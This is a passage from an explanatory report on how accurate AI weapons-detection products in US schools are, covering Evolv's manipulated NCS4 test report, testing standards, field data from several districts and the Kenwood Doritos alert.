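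The "fewer than 1%" figure also reflects staff decisions, which may differ from what the camera recorded. School safety staff either validate an alert and notify police, or cancel it. At Kenwood, they canceled the alert within two minutes, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025). Police still came because the principal had contacted the school's police officer. The most harmful alert in the district's record may therefore count as one that did not require police.

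None of these percentages is a false alarm rate, which would require knowing how much harmless activity the software watched without raising a flag. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff have received "thousands" of alerts. Suppose there were 5,000 in two years. With 9,500 cameras running every day, the district would have received about one alert for every 1,400 days of video from a single camera. Before filtering, the software would have raised a flag about once every 55 days per camera. Omnilert could correctly call that a tiny false alarm rate, and the students could also correctly say that 99% of alerts were false. Neither figure would show how many guns the software missed.

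The complaint also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present at Kenwood. If such scores were true probabilities, nine of every ten alerts with that score would show a gun. That is hard to believe when fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts required police, unless very few alerts score that high. The score more likely reflects how closely the image resembled the gun pictures used to train the software, without accounting for how rarely a teenager outside a gym is holding a gun. A school employee who reads "90%" on a phone has no reason to know that it may not be the chance that a gun is present.

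### Questions that expose a weak figure

A buyer should first ask which weapons the figure covers. A scanner that detects 95% of pistols and 40% of knives would score 84% in a test with 80 pistols and 20 knives, but about 68% in a test with equal numbers of each. A vendor could honestly report either figure, so the buyer needs a separate rate for each kind of weapon. For camera software, the buyer also needs to know the test conditions. A student injured in the Antioch High School shooting sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that it had not adequately disclosed limits involving camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has yet upheld those allegations.

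Accuracy also depends on the sensitivity setting. A vendor could truthfully quote a detection rate from the highest setting and a false alarm rate from the lowest, but no school could get both rates at once. The buyer should ask for both rates from one test, run at the setting the school will use and with laptops and instrument cases like those its students carry. It should also ask how many weapons the testers carried through, because a perfect score on only a few is weak evidence of a high detection rate.

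The denominator can also cause confusion, as it did with Kansas's 5% limit on false positives. A buyer can avoid this by asking for the four counts in the table above instead of a percentage. Anyone at the district can then calculate the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the confirmed share. The detection rate can't be calculated if the vendor has no count of missed weapons.

Finally, the buyer should ask who decided whether each alert was right. In a controlled test, the tester knows what is in the bag because the tester packed it. In daily use, the decision may fall to the vendor, a guard or a police officer who arrived after everyone had left. Some alerts will remain unexplained, and the buyer should ask how many there were and whether the vendor counted them as correct.

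## Who tests the systems, and how independent are the tests?

Vendors can cite several kinds of testing, from trials in their own laboratories to studies in scientific journals, and they tend to call all of it "validation" in sales material. What a test proves depends mostly on who chose the test conditions and who could change the report.

| Kind of test | Who runs it | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
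|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | The vendor | The product can work in conditions that the vendor chose | How many poor results the vendor left out |
| Commissioned | An outside body that the vendor pays | Someone outside the company saw it work | Who set the criteria and approved the report |
| Government approval | An agency that reviews an application | The product met the agency's legal criteria | The error rates, unless the agency publishes them |
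| Standing public evaluation | A public laboratory that gives every entrant the same test | How named products compare | How a product performs in a particular building |
| Peer-reviewed study | Researchers, with other researchers checking the work | The method held up to expert criticism | Whether the product on sale matches the version in the study |

A test paid for by the manufacturer can still be useful if the laboratory follows a published standard and the manufacturer can't change the findings. Makers of electrical goods routinely have their products tested this way. The best-documented test of an AI entrance scanner had neither safeguard.

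### Evolv's score of 2.84

In October 2021, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tried out Evolv Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The center invites security professionals to rate a product from zero to three at a real venue, and publishes a white paper to help venue managers decide what to buy. The raters for Evolv Express were a retired Secret Service agent and two security representatives from live events and professional sports. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (Raby, 2024), an investor's lawsuit, quotes a blog post in which Evolv vice president Richard Abraham stressed that the company had not picked the raters.

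The white paper, published in March 2022, gave Evolv Express an average score of 2.84 across 41 areas. Abraham called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party". Evolv's chief executive told investors that the score was the highest for any scanner of its type.

NCS4 also wrote a longer, unpublished version of its report, which ran to 52 pages compared with 25 for the public one, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. The private version gave the scanner 1.3 out of three for large knives. The scanner missed them in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, or ten times, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. NBC Chicago reports the same result as a 58% detection rate. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* gives a detection rate of 53%, which no whole number of detections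 out of 24 can produce, so IPVM may have averaged the rates for different knives or counted other walk-throughs.

Twenty-four walk-throughs are too few to give a precise rate. If they were a fair sample, the true detection rate for large knives could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 76%, and even 76% is far from reliable. The scanner did better on guns, although it missed very small pistols twice and detected 92% of them overall.

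IPVM reported that the evaluators ran the scanner at one of its highest sensitivity settings. A school that uses a lower setting should therefore expect more misses. The setting can matter for guns too. Kenneth Trump's *School Metal Detectors and Weapons Detection Systems* describes a case from October 2026 in which a student brought a loaded handgun into a high school in Kalamazoo, Michigan. The superintendent said the school's detector had been running at "standard" sensitivity, and the district then raised it. Accounts conflict over whether the detector sounded an alarm, so the setting may not explain what happened.

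### How the misses left the report

IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents through a public records request and shared them with BBC News. NBC Chicago reported that the university had released the private report by mistake. The university later refused to give the station a copy.

The emails show that Evolv largely wrote the criteria. NCS4 sent it a template in July 2021, and Evolv delivered the final list the day before the test. That list gave trivial features the same weight as detection, so a red icon for a lost tablet connection counted as much as finding knives. If all 41 areas carried equal weight, a scanner that missed every knife would have scored 2.81 instead of 2.84. NCS4 also didn't test laptops or umbrellas, although large harmless items like these cause many of the false alarms in schools.

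Evolv saw a draft in December 2021, and Abraham replied that the results "appear lower than expected". Over the next three months, the company and the center went through at least 14 drafts. In a version dated January 19, an Evolv employee deleted the 1.3 score and the conclusion that the scanner did not detect knives consistently. The public version replaced eight detection scores with one average of 2.7. It also left out the evaluators' recommendation of "full transparency to potential customers".

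IPVM found a draft agreement under which Evolv would pay NCS4 a fixed price for the test. Two people familiar with the costs estimated that price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, at a list price of $10,000 each. The white paper did not disclose the payment arrangement or the sponsorships.

NCS4 replied that it had kept control of the document, used tracked changes only to collect feedback, and not edited any ratings. Evolv said it had never asked for changes to the scores, but in the emails its marketing chief asked the day before publication whether NCS4 could delete a 2.3 for the audible alarm. NCS4 kept that score, but another low score, for a feature that lets users explore different sensitivity settings, disappeared. NCS4 said the evaluators had not observed the feature adequately, although the first draft listed ratings from all three of them.

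NCS4 added that its white papers are "not research output or a validation of capabilities". Abraham had presented this one as "third party validation".

IPVM calls the white paper marketing disguised as research. IPVM has often criticized Evolv, which had refused to let it test the scanner, but IPVM's account is based on drafts and emails that BBC News also saw. Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions when the BBC asked about them. The FTC later made similar allegations. According to Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, the FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information, and sponsored luncheons, all without telling customers. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

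The evaluators seem to have done their job, since they recorded the misses and asked for disclosure. The problem was that Evolv influenced the criteria and the published text. A buyer who receives a test that the vendor commissioned should therefore ask the tester for the full report.

### What SAFETY Act approval proves

Evolv's chief executive cited the NCS4 score to investors along with the company's SAFETY Act designation, and Kansas made the same designation a condition of its tender. Congress passed the act in 2002 because it feared that the threat of ruinous lawsuits after a terrorist attack would keep useful security products off the market.

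The Department of Homeland Security can grant three levels of liability protection. The lowest, a developmental designation, covers a promising product that still needs testing. A full designation caps the vendor's liability at an insurance amount the department sets, rules out punitive damages, and sends lawsuits to federal court. Certification adds a presumption that the vendor can use the government contractor defense, which a plaintiff can overcome only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in the vendor's application. These protections apply only if the Secretary determines that an attack was an act of terrorism. A lawsuit over a school stabbing or a student whom police wrongly handcuffed would almost certainly go ahead as usual.

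Approval involves some scrutiny of whether a product works. For a designation, the department considers earlier government use, evidence of effectiveness and scientific studies. For certification, it also checks that the product performs as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe. Other criteria concern the size of the legal risk and whether the vendor would hold the product back without protection. Reviewers work mainly from the vendor's application, which can include commissioned tests, so an approval and a commissioned test may not be independent evidence. A school can reasonably take a designation as a sign that somebody examined the product. But the department doesn't publish detection or false alarm rates with its approvals, so the school can't use a designation to compare two scanners.

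### Standards for walk-through detectors

A technical standard fixes the test objects, the procedure, and usually a pass mark in advance, which makes it harder for a vendor to shape the test. Ordinary metal detectors have had such standards for decades. NIJ's *Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection*, from the research arm of the US Justice Department, gives purchasing officials requirements they can copy into a tender. ASTM (2004), from a standards organization, defined a ratio for how well a detector distinguishes a weapon from innocent possessions, a task that vendors now assign to AI.

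Detection is difficult to measure well. Paulter, in *Development of test methods to rigorously, reproducibly, and accurately measure the detection*, argued that the existing standard methods could not do so and that exhaustive testing would cost too much. Researchers at his agency, NIST, found that a person's height, build, speed and path can all change the alarm signal. Security Magazine reported that they worked out how a robot could instead carry a few objects along one path.

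ASTM's *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Walk-Through Metal Detectors* (2022) requires a detector to catch at least 95% of the test weapons in a size class and alarm on fewer than 15% of the harmless test objects, both with 95% confidence and at the same sensitivity setting. To show a 95% detection rate with that confidence, a tester would need 59 walk-throughs without a miss. A perfect score in 24 walk-throughs, the number NCS4 used for large knives, would support a detection rate of only 88% at the same confidence level.

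The standard has eight size classes, from very large steel handguns down to blades shorter than six centimeters, and the manufacturer chooses which ones to claim. A detector could meet the standard for large handguns and still miss most knives. The standard lists schools as a typical location for the four largest classes, and the fourth includes knives with blades of about 7.5 to 12 centimeters. But it provides harmless test objects only for the three largest. A school could therefore learn how well a detector finds these knives, but not how many false alarms it raises at the setting needed to find them.

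The standard's performance requirements don't mention AI. They could still apply to an AI scanner, because a tester can count alarms without knowing how the software classifies objects. But the standard uses stand-ins that imitate a weapon's electromagnetic properties, and software trained on real guns might respond differently to the stand-ins. A vendor can also change the software after the test.

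The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) has a test designed for scanners like Evolv's. Its *Discriminative Metal Detection Systems Test Method* covers devices that try to tell larger weapons from everyday items, whatever technology they use. It is one of three related methods that measure detection and nuisance alarms, according to City Security Magazine's *High Footfall Screening*. NPSA sets no pass mark and leaves each site to decide what is good enough. When Thruvision, a British scanner company, used one of these methods, NPSA confirmed that the company had followed it and reported the results accurately (*UK security firm Thruvision's threat detection system tested by NPSA*, 2025). In a release about a newer model, Thruvision (2026) acknowledged that the testing "is not pass/fail".

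In a February 2024 press release, Evolv listed NPSA among the testers that had found its scanner "highly effective". The BBC discovered that NPSA does not do this kind of testing. Evolv then said that another company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the scanner using NPSA's standards. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Metrix confirmed it had run tests but said it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system". A test without a pass mark is useful to buyers only if they can see the two error rates.

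None of these standards covers camera gun detection or gunshot detection, since they all assume that a person walks through or past a scanner.

### What researchers have published

Undark could find no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well any commercial AI weapons detection system works, in schools or anywhere else. It describes a 2024 review of about 10,500 papers on AI, security and weapons identification by a team at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil. Only 13 dealt with computer vision in schools and other public places, and the team noted a lack of studies in educational settings. That share is small partly because broad searches return thousands of irrelevant papers. Even those 13 papers are of little use to a school evaluating entrance scanners, which don't rely on video to find weapons.

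Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a paper on the limits of visual gun detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. Researchers often test the software on images in which guns are common and easy to see, but school cameras usually film from high on a wall and almost never have a gun in view.

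### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST has run public evaluations of face recognition since 2000. Developers send it working software, and NIST runs the software on its own computers with photographs the developers have never seen, including visa and police photographs. The developers can't train on these photographs or adjust the software after seeing the results. NIST measures how often each algorithm matches photographs of two different people and how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person. It publishes both rates under the developer's name, so a buyer can compare how often two products miss a correct match when both have the same low rate of false matches.

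Because NIST controls the test, it can publish results that vendors dislike. In 2019 it compared 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that many produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. The public record also makes it easier to check doubtful claims, such as the NIST ranking that SN Technologies cited in Lockport.

In these evaluations, NIST tests software, not a school's cameras or staff. Companies enter voluntarily, and the product a company sells may differ from the algorithm it submitted.

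This approach could apply fairly directly to camera gun detection. A public laboratory could film actors carrying guns, toy guns, phones and umbrellas through real schools, at different distances and in different light, and add thousands of hours of video without guns. It would run each vendor's software on this footage at several sensitivity settings and publish the share of guns found and the number of false alarms per 1,000 hours for each setting. The laboratory would have to keep the footage secret and replace it from time to time.

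Entrance scanners would be harder to test because vendors would have to ship the machines. The laboratory would need real weapons, bags packed like students' bags, and either robots or many volunteers of different builds. It would also have to repeat the test after major software updates. The test would need funding, but one national test would cost far less than separate tests by hundreds of districts.

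Test data is also scarce. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) summarizes an EU-funded study of baggage and parcel scanners, whose vendors also make claims that outsiders have struggled to verify. The study recommends testing and certification standards that keep up with new weapons, such as 3D-printed guns, and a shared European library of scans for training and testing AI. The library's managers would have to reserve some scans for testing, because testing software on images it was trained on overstates its performance.

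### Would publishing the misses help attackers?

Evolv objects that publishing detailed results would provide "a blueprint of how to get around the security screening process". The objection is serious, and BBC News accepted part of it, withholding details about explosives when it reported on the private NCS4 findings.

But the BBC also reported a failure without explaining how to exploit it. It gave the miss rate for large knives as a group and named no models. A public evaluation could do the same for handguns, long guns and large knives. An attacker could still learn from those broad figures that a knife is more likely to get through than a gun, so publication carries some risk. Students who walk through a scanner every morning can learn this anyway, but parents and school board members have no such way to find out. After the stabbing in Utica, staff at other schools in the district found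 knives on three students who had come in through Evolv scanners. The superintendent says in BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* that the students "all said they walked right through".

Published lists of approved aviation security equipment give attackers even less information and still help buyers. The UK government's *Aviation security screening approved equipment list* names machines that have met British and international performance standards in tests at recognized centers. Airports can see that a machine passed, and the detailed results can stay confidential. A similar list for schools would need a pass mark that covers the weapons students bring, including knives.

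Evolv prefers to inform customers privately, and it lets prospective buyers read the full NCS4 report if they sign a confidentiality agreement. WCNC reported that Columbus City Schools, in the city where NCS4 ran the test, bought scanners without receiving a copy. Private disclosure could work for buyers only if all of them saw the report before signing a contract. Evolv did not answer when the BBC asked whether it had told schools about the knife results. A school board that signs the agreement and reads the report can't tell parents why it bought the scanners or turned them down.

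## What have buyers measured in daily use?

A school that screens students every morning can learn what a test at a stadium can't, such as how often a binder sets off the alarm. Few buyers publish their counts, and many of the public figures came out only after an attack, a press inquiry or a records request.

### Utica's scanners

In March 2022, the school district in Utica, New York, spent $3.7 million on Evolv scanners for 13 schools. WIBX 950's *Utica schools will phase out new $3 million weapons detector* reports that the school board approved the purchase after hearing that the system would keep all weapons out of the schools. On October 31, a student at Proctor High School carried a knife past the scanners and stabbed a classmate. BBC News reports that the knife was more than nine inches long, while the FTC says it was seven. One figure may leave out the handle.

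The district investigated and concluded that the system "was not designed to detect knives". Superintendent Brian Nolan said it suited stadiums, where the main aim is to keep out guns that could kill many people. Evolv later told ABC News that its platform had a "proven ability to consistently detect a wide variety of threats", and denied the allegations in the injured student's lawsuit.

After the stabbing, school officials raised the scanners' sensitivity. According to the FTC, the false alarm rate then reached 50%, and KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that this was double the earlier rate. If both are right, the scanners had been wrongly stopping about one student in four at the earlier setting, when they missed the knife. Neither source reports how many students the rate is based on or how many more knives the scanners found at the higher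 setting.

Evolv introduced a setting in 2023 meant to find more knives. The company warned that some knives would still get through, that false alarms would rise, and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and pass harmless items around the scanner by hand. The FTC said these steps made the system more like a cheaper metal detector.

By then Utica had replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors and added bag scanners. Students now took longer to get in, according to Education Week (2023). The district had planned to phase out Evolv everywhere, but it kept the scanners at its other 12 schools because, Nolan said, it could not afford to get rid of them.

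The three knives that staff later found in those schools, each because somebody reported it, were a seven-inch knife, a curved blade with finger holes, and a pocket knife. If the students told the truth about walking through the scanners, Utica had four known misses within about a year of installation, which is enough to show that knives could get through but not to estimate how often.

### The New York subway pilot

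In the summer of 2024, New York police tested Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. Mayor Eric Adams called the pilot his administration's "Sputnik moment", and in late August, after it ended, he described it as "very impressive", according to ArcaMax. The police released no results until October, when they issued a short statement after City & State (2024) wrote about their silence.

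ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports official figures of 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. The police put the false positive rate at 4.29%, which is 118 divided by all 2,749 scans. Unlike most field figures, this rate comes with both numbers, so anyone can check it. With a sample this large, the true rate for similar riders at the same setting is probably between 3.5% and 5.1%.

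If the scanners flagged all 12 knives, they raised 130 alarms and about 9% were correct. A school could expect a far lower share for guns, mainly because many more people carry knives than guns. The police would not say whether the 12 included pocket knives and other tools that riders are allowed to carry. If most of the 12 were allowed, much less than 9% of the alarms found a prohibited weapon.

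The Legal Aid Society, which represents low-income New Yorkers, called the pilot "objectively a failure", but finding no guns is weak evidence for that. Evolv reports about one firearm per 35,000 screenings in schools. At that rate, we would expect 0.08 guns in 2,749 scans. Even if one rider in 1,000 had carried a gun and the scanners had caught every one, there would have been a 6% chance of finding none. Riders could also refuse the search, and the police did not say how many did. The pilot was too small to show whether the scanners could find guns in the subway, so it doesn't support the mayor's praise either.

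It also showed little about how much time and staff screening would require. The scanners averaged about 91 scans a day across the whole pilot, or fewer than five per station. The police did not report how long each screening took or how many officers it required, although fast screening with few staff is a large part of what Evolv sells. In October a police spokesperson said the department was still evaluating the pilot and had not signed a contract. The city's Department of Investigation was also looking into the pilot.

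The subway's 4.3% and Utica's 50% could both be accurate for the same model. Most subway riders don't carry a student's laptop, binder and metal water bottle, and the police did not disclose their sensitivity setting. A school district will probably see a higher rate than the subway did.

### Finds and false alarms at other schools

The school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on Evolv scanners for five high schools. According to data the district shared with NBC Chicago, the scanners found five knives, any of which might have hurt someone, and repeatedly raised false alarms on laptops and other harmless devices.

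Dorchester County, Maryland, reportedly had 250 false alarms for every real weapon between September 2021 and June 2022. That would mean about 0.4% of alarms were correct, compared with 9% in the subway. The figure deserves some caution because it comes secondhand from *AI weapons detection system concerns*, a page by Insight Security, a company in the security business.

Even a count of false alarms can be wrong. When a gun got into a school in Ambridge, Pennsylvania, Evolv told CBS News that the scanner had "alerted on the student's backpack" but that the district had failed to find the gun inside. If so, the guard who searched the bag would have logged a false alarm. A district that searches carelessly will therefore record some detected weapons as false alarms, making the scanner look worse than it is.

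Ambridge also told parents not to let their children bring metal objects to school, and students had to give up three-ring binders. Rules like these can reduce false alarms without any change to the scanner, so a buyer comparing two districts' false alarm rates should ask what each district lets students carry.

Misses can be just as hard to classify. After a 15-year-old was stabbed at McKinley High School in Buffalo, which uses Evolv scanners, officials reviewed camera footage to find out how the knife had got in, according to WKBW's *How did a knife make it into McKinley High School*. The knife counts as a miss only if it was carried through a scanner, and it could have come in through another door or a window.

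Some districts are satisfied with their scanners. Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 to lease scanners for four years and $250,000 a year for security staff to run them, so over four years the staff cost more than three times as much as the machines. A spokesperson told KSL that the district had seen "a strong correlation" between the scanners' arrival and a drop in weapons brought onto campus. Students may well have started leaving weapons at home, but the district knows only about the weapons it finds, and that number would also fall if more weapons got past the scanners.

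### Hempfield's Wi-Fi detector

CurvePoint, spun out of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, is developing a gun detector that doesn't require people to walk through lanes. Small devices near the doors send out Wi-Fi signals and measure how people and the objects they carry reflect and distort the signals. Software then checks these measurements for the pattern of a concealed gun.

Hempfield Area High School, southeast of Pittsburgh, installed CurvePoint's AI weapon detector at five doorways in December 2025. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reports that CurvePoint would install the equipment free in 15 pilot districts and test it until about April. The districts would sign contracts only if the equipment met certain performance criteria. Hempfield's agreement set a monitoring fee of $60,000 a year for the first three years.

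Skip Smith, CurvePoint's chief executive, said the system had identified concealed weapons with 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate in laboratory tests. He acknowledged that weapons or hiding places in a real school might differ from those the software had been trained on. No independent party had audited the figures. In StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons*, Smith said he would be glad to discuss an independent review in April, once the system was running.

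Even the 4% false positive rate measured in the laboratory would have created a lot of work for staff. At a school with 1,000 students, it means about 40 false alarms each morning. Staff at an entrance scanner can stop a student on the spot, but CurvePoint's software alerts staff by text, email or dashboard, so somebody would have to find each of the 40 students in the building. Hempfield's director of safety, Jamie Schmidt, had liked the system partly because it "really doesn't put any more work on our staff".

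By November 2026, a Pennsylvania high school had switched off its AI weapons detector because it kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made the system its main form of screening. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," said the superintendent, Mark Holtzman. He didn't give the actual figure or say how well the system had detected guns.

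Smith said that Hempfield had been "a testing and evaluation site", not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges" for the unreliable results. That description of the site fits the terms of the pilot, and a company should be able to test an unfinished product in a real building without anyone treating every error as a scandal. But his explanation for the results is less reassuring, because the environment was an ordinary high school, the kind of place where the company intends to sell the product.

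Nearby Chartiers Valley, the first district to try the system, had signed a five-year contract and begun installing devices in all four of its schools in the fall of 2025. Its superintendent, Daniel Castagna, had watched students walk past the sensors during testing and said the model was "getting crisper and more accurate". It is encouraging that the model stopped confusing pens with guns, but watching it improve doesn't replace a count of its errors. CurvePoint now says it is not supporting any operational deployments, which suggests that Chartiers Valley doesn't have a working system either.

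Hempfield tested the system first and never launched it full-time, so it will get its money back. It is open to testing CurvePoint's technology again.

In the meantime, the high school is relying on OpenGate, a walk-through detector made by CEIA that the district has used in its secondary schools for about two years. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the district spent $121,000 from a federal grant on more of these detectors for its five elementary schools.

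CEIA markets OpenGate for "large mass casualty metal threats" and says it is not designed to catch anything smaller than a tactical knife, according to The Current's *The latest school weapons detection tech can miss serious threats, experts say* (2024). A detector that doesn't respond to small objects will raise fewer false alarms, so two quiet years at Hempfield don't show that OpenGate would catch a small knife.

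### What districts recorded about message scanning

When software flags a student's message, staff can read the text and decide whether it was worth their attention. Districts that keep records of those decisions can roughly estimate the confirmed share of flags, a figure vendors rarely publish.

Lawrence, Kansas, has one of the fullest public records of daily use. In November 2023 its school district began using Gaggle, a service in which AI and human moderators scan students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence, drug use and bullying. In the first weeks Gaggle made 408 detections, 188 of which led to alerts, and a district leader apologized to staff for the number of alerts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has inundated district*. The other 220 detections were minor violations such as profanity, which Gaggle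 logs without alerting anyone.

The Associated Press later obtained ten months of data through a records request. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

More than a third of the alerts were therefore about something staff considered real, a far higher share than any weapons detector described above achieved. This is partly because worrying messages are much more common than guns, and partly because the category is broad. An alert about bullying or drug use could count as real without any threat of violence. Officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" meant 60 in those ten months, such threats would be about 5% of the alerts. A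 school might reasonably accept 19 less urgent alerts to learn of one student in danger of suicide, provided that the other students come to no harm.

Gaggle flagged photographs by students in one class as possible nudity, and the principal's office called the students in. The software had already deleted the pictures from their accounts, so the students could prove the mistake only if they had copies elsewhere. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Deleting flagged files can also remove the evidence reviewers need to count the system's errors.

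The school board voted six to one in July 2024 to renew the subscription, at $53,411 for the year. Then-superintendent Anthony Lewis said the software had helped save students' lives, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school board approves renewal of Gaggle software* (2024). He may be right, and saving a few lives would outweigh a great many mistaken alerts.

Lawrence let its Gaggle contract end in the summer of 2025 and switched to ManagedMethods. Officials cited cost, not errors, as the reason. The Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025) reported that the new software cost $14,700 for the school year, below the $20,000 threshold for board approval, so the board never voted on it. By the time of the switch, current and former students had sued the district over Gaggle. In 2026 a federal judge ordered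 the district to pay the students' attorney fees in a dispute over public records and called its response to their request "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*.

Counts from different districts are hard to compare. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, less than half the number Lawrence received in ten months. Polk's officers may have counted only the alerts that reached them. Those alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalization cases, but that number measures officials' responses rather than the software's accuracy.

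Vancouver, Washington, counted the students flagged rather than the alerts. According to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students between October 2023 and October 2024, about 10% of enrollment, including about one in four at the district's arts school. One counselor there said even a false alarm gave her a chance to meet a student she didn't know. Staff who see false alarms that way may have little reason to record them as mistakes.

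Reading the message doesn't always show whether an alert was correct. In 2023 police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle's software flagged a violent, racist remark she had made in a chat with friends. Her mother says the context showed it was a joke, and Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated it as a "teachable moment". One district could log such a case as a confirmed threat and another as a false alarm.

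### Chicago's count of gunshot alerts

Buyers' evidence on gunshot detection comes from what officers find when they respond to alerts. *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, examined all 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts that the city's dispatchers sent to police between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%.

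The records showed no outcome for 8,346 of the alerts. Leaving those out raises the share with evidence of a gun crime to 10.9%. If all of them had turned up such evidence, the share would have been 26%, so in at least 74% of cases officers went out and reported none. The result is close to the MacArthur Justice Center's earlier figure of 89% of alerts without a gun-related crime, but both counts rely on Chicago police records, so neither independently confirms the other.

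SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects that the inspector general studied how police used the system, not how accurate it was, and that the data were incomplete. Both points are fair, and the inspector general acknowledged that the data might not support a well-informed judgment on whether ShotSpotter was worth the money. But a city also needs to know what its officers find when they respond to an alert, and in Chicago they found evidence of a gun crime about one time in eleven. That figure would help a police chief decide where to send patrol cars, even if a real shot had triggered every alert.

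### Why daily records rarely show misses

Daily records can give a reasonable count of false alarms, because staff search whoever sets off the scanner, but they include a missed weapon only if something else reveals it. Misses were discovered through a stabbing and then three tips in Utica, and through a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. Gunshot detection is a partial exception, because a wounded person or an emergency call can reveal a shot that the microphones missed.

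Buyers can measure misses in other ways, but some work only for common weapons.

| Method | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log of alarms and searches | False alarms and weapons found | Shows almost no misses |
| Investigation after an attack | Whether one weapon got past the system | Says little about how often that happens |
| Random searches of people the system cleared | Misses of common items, such as pocket knives | Would almost never find a gun |
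| Planted test weapons | The detection rate for each kind of weapon | Testers may not hide weapons as students do |

Guns are too rare for random searches to show how often a scanner misses them. In the earlier example of a school with 1,500 students, the scanner missed about one gun every two years while clearing roughly 256,000 entries a year. If guards searched 1% of the people it cleared, they would do more than 2,500 extra searches a year and find a missed gun about once every 200 years. A few weeks of searches might be enough to reveal that the scanner is missing pocket knives.

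Testing with planted weapons avoids this difficulty because the tester decides how many weapons go through the door. None of the published figures from Utica, the subway, Lawrence or Chicago came from such a test. Testing at a school entrance would require safe test pieces, close supervision and a time when no students were around. To test message scanning, a staff member could type 50 invented threats and 50 harmless essays into a test account and see which ones produced an alert.

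## Does human review of alerts correct the errors?

Vendors of camera gun detection accept that their software sometimes mistakes harmless objects for guns, but they say a person checks each alert before anyone acts on it. Baltimore County's schools paid for such checks. According to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023), the school board approved a $2.66 million contract with Omnilert in August 2023 that runs through May 2027. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) reported that the rollout was billed as the largest of its kind in the country. According to Matthews, the state's inspector general for education later found that the district allocated $560,000 a year to Omnilert's monitoring service, about $5.09 per student. Omnilert's staff review what the software flags, and the district's safety staff check whatever the company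 forwards.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, four football players were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home, eating Doritos that their coach had given them. Baltimore County Public Schools published the following timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
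| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The students' lawsuit alleges that six police cruisers were at the scene by 7:21 (Raw Story, *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos*, 2026). Eight officers ran toward the students, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four, according to the complaint as summarized in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). They found no weapon. One officer allegedly told the students, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

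Body camera footage shows the officers then looking at the alert image together and concluding that it looked more like a bag, WMAR reported. They had already searched the students, so they had the benefit of hindsight. The three officials who canceled the alert did not, so their decision is better evidence that a careful person could recognize the mistake. Omnilert's reviewers had forwarded the same alert. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The spokesperson declined to share the image, citing the company's privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge how difficult the call was.

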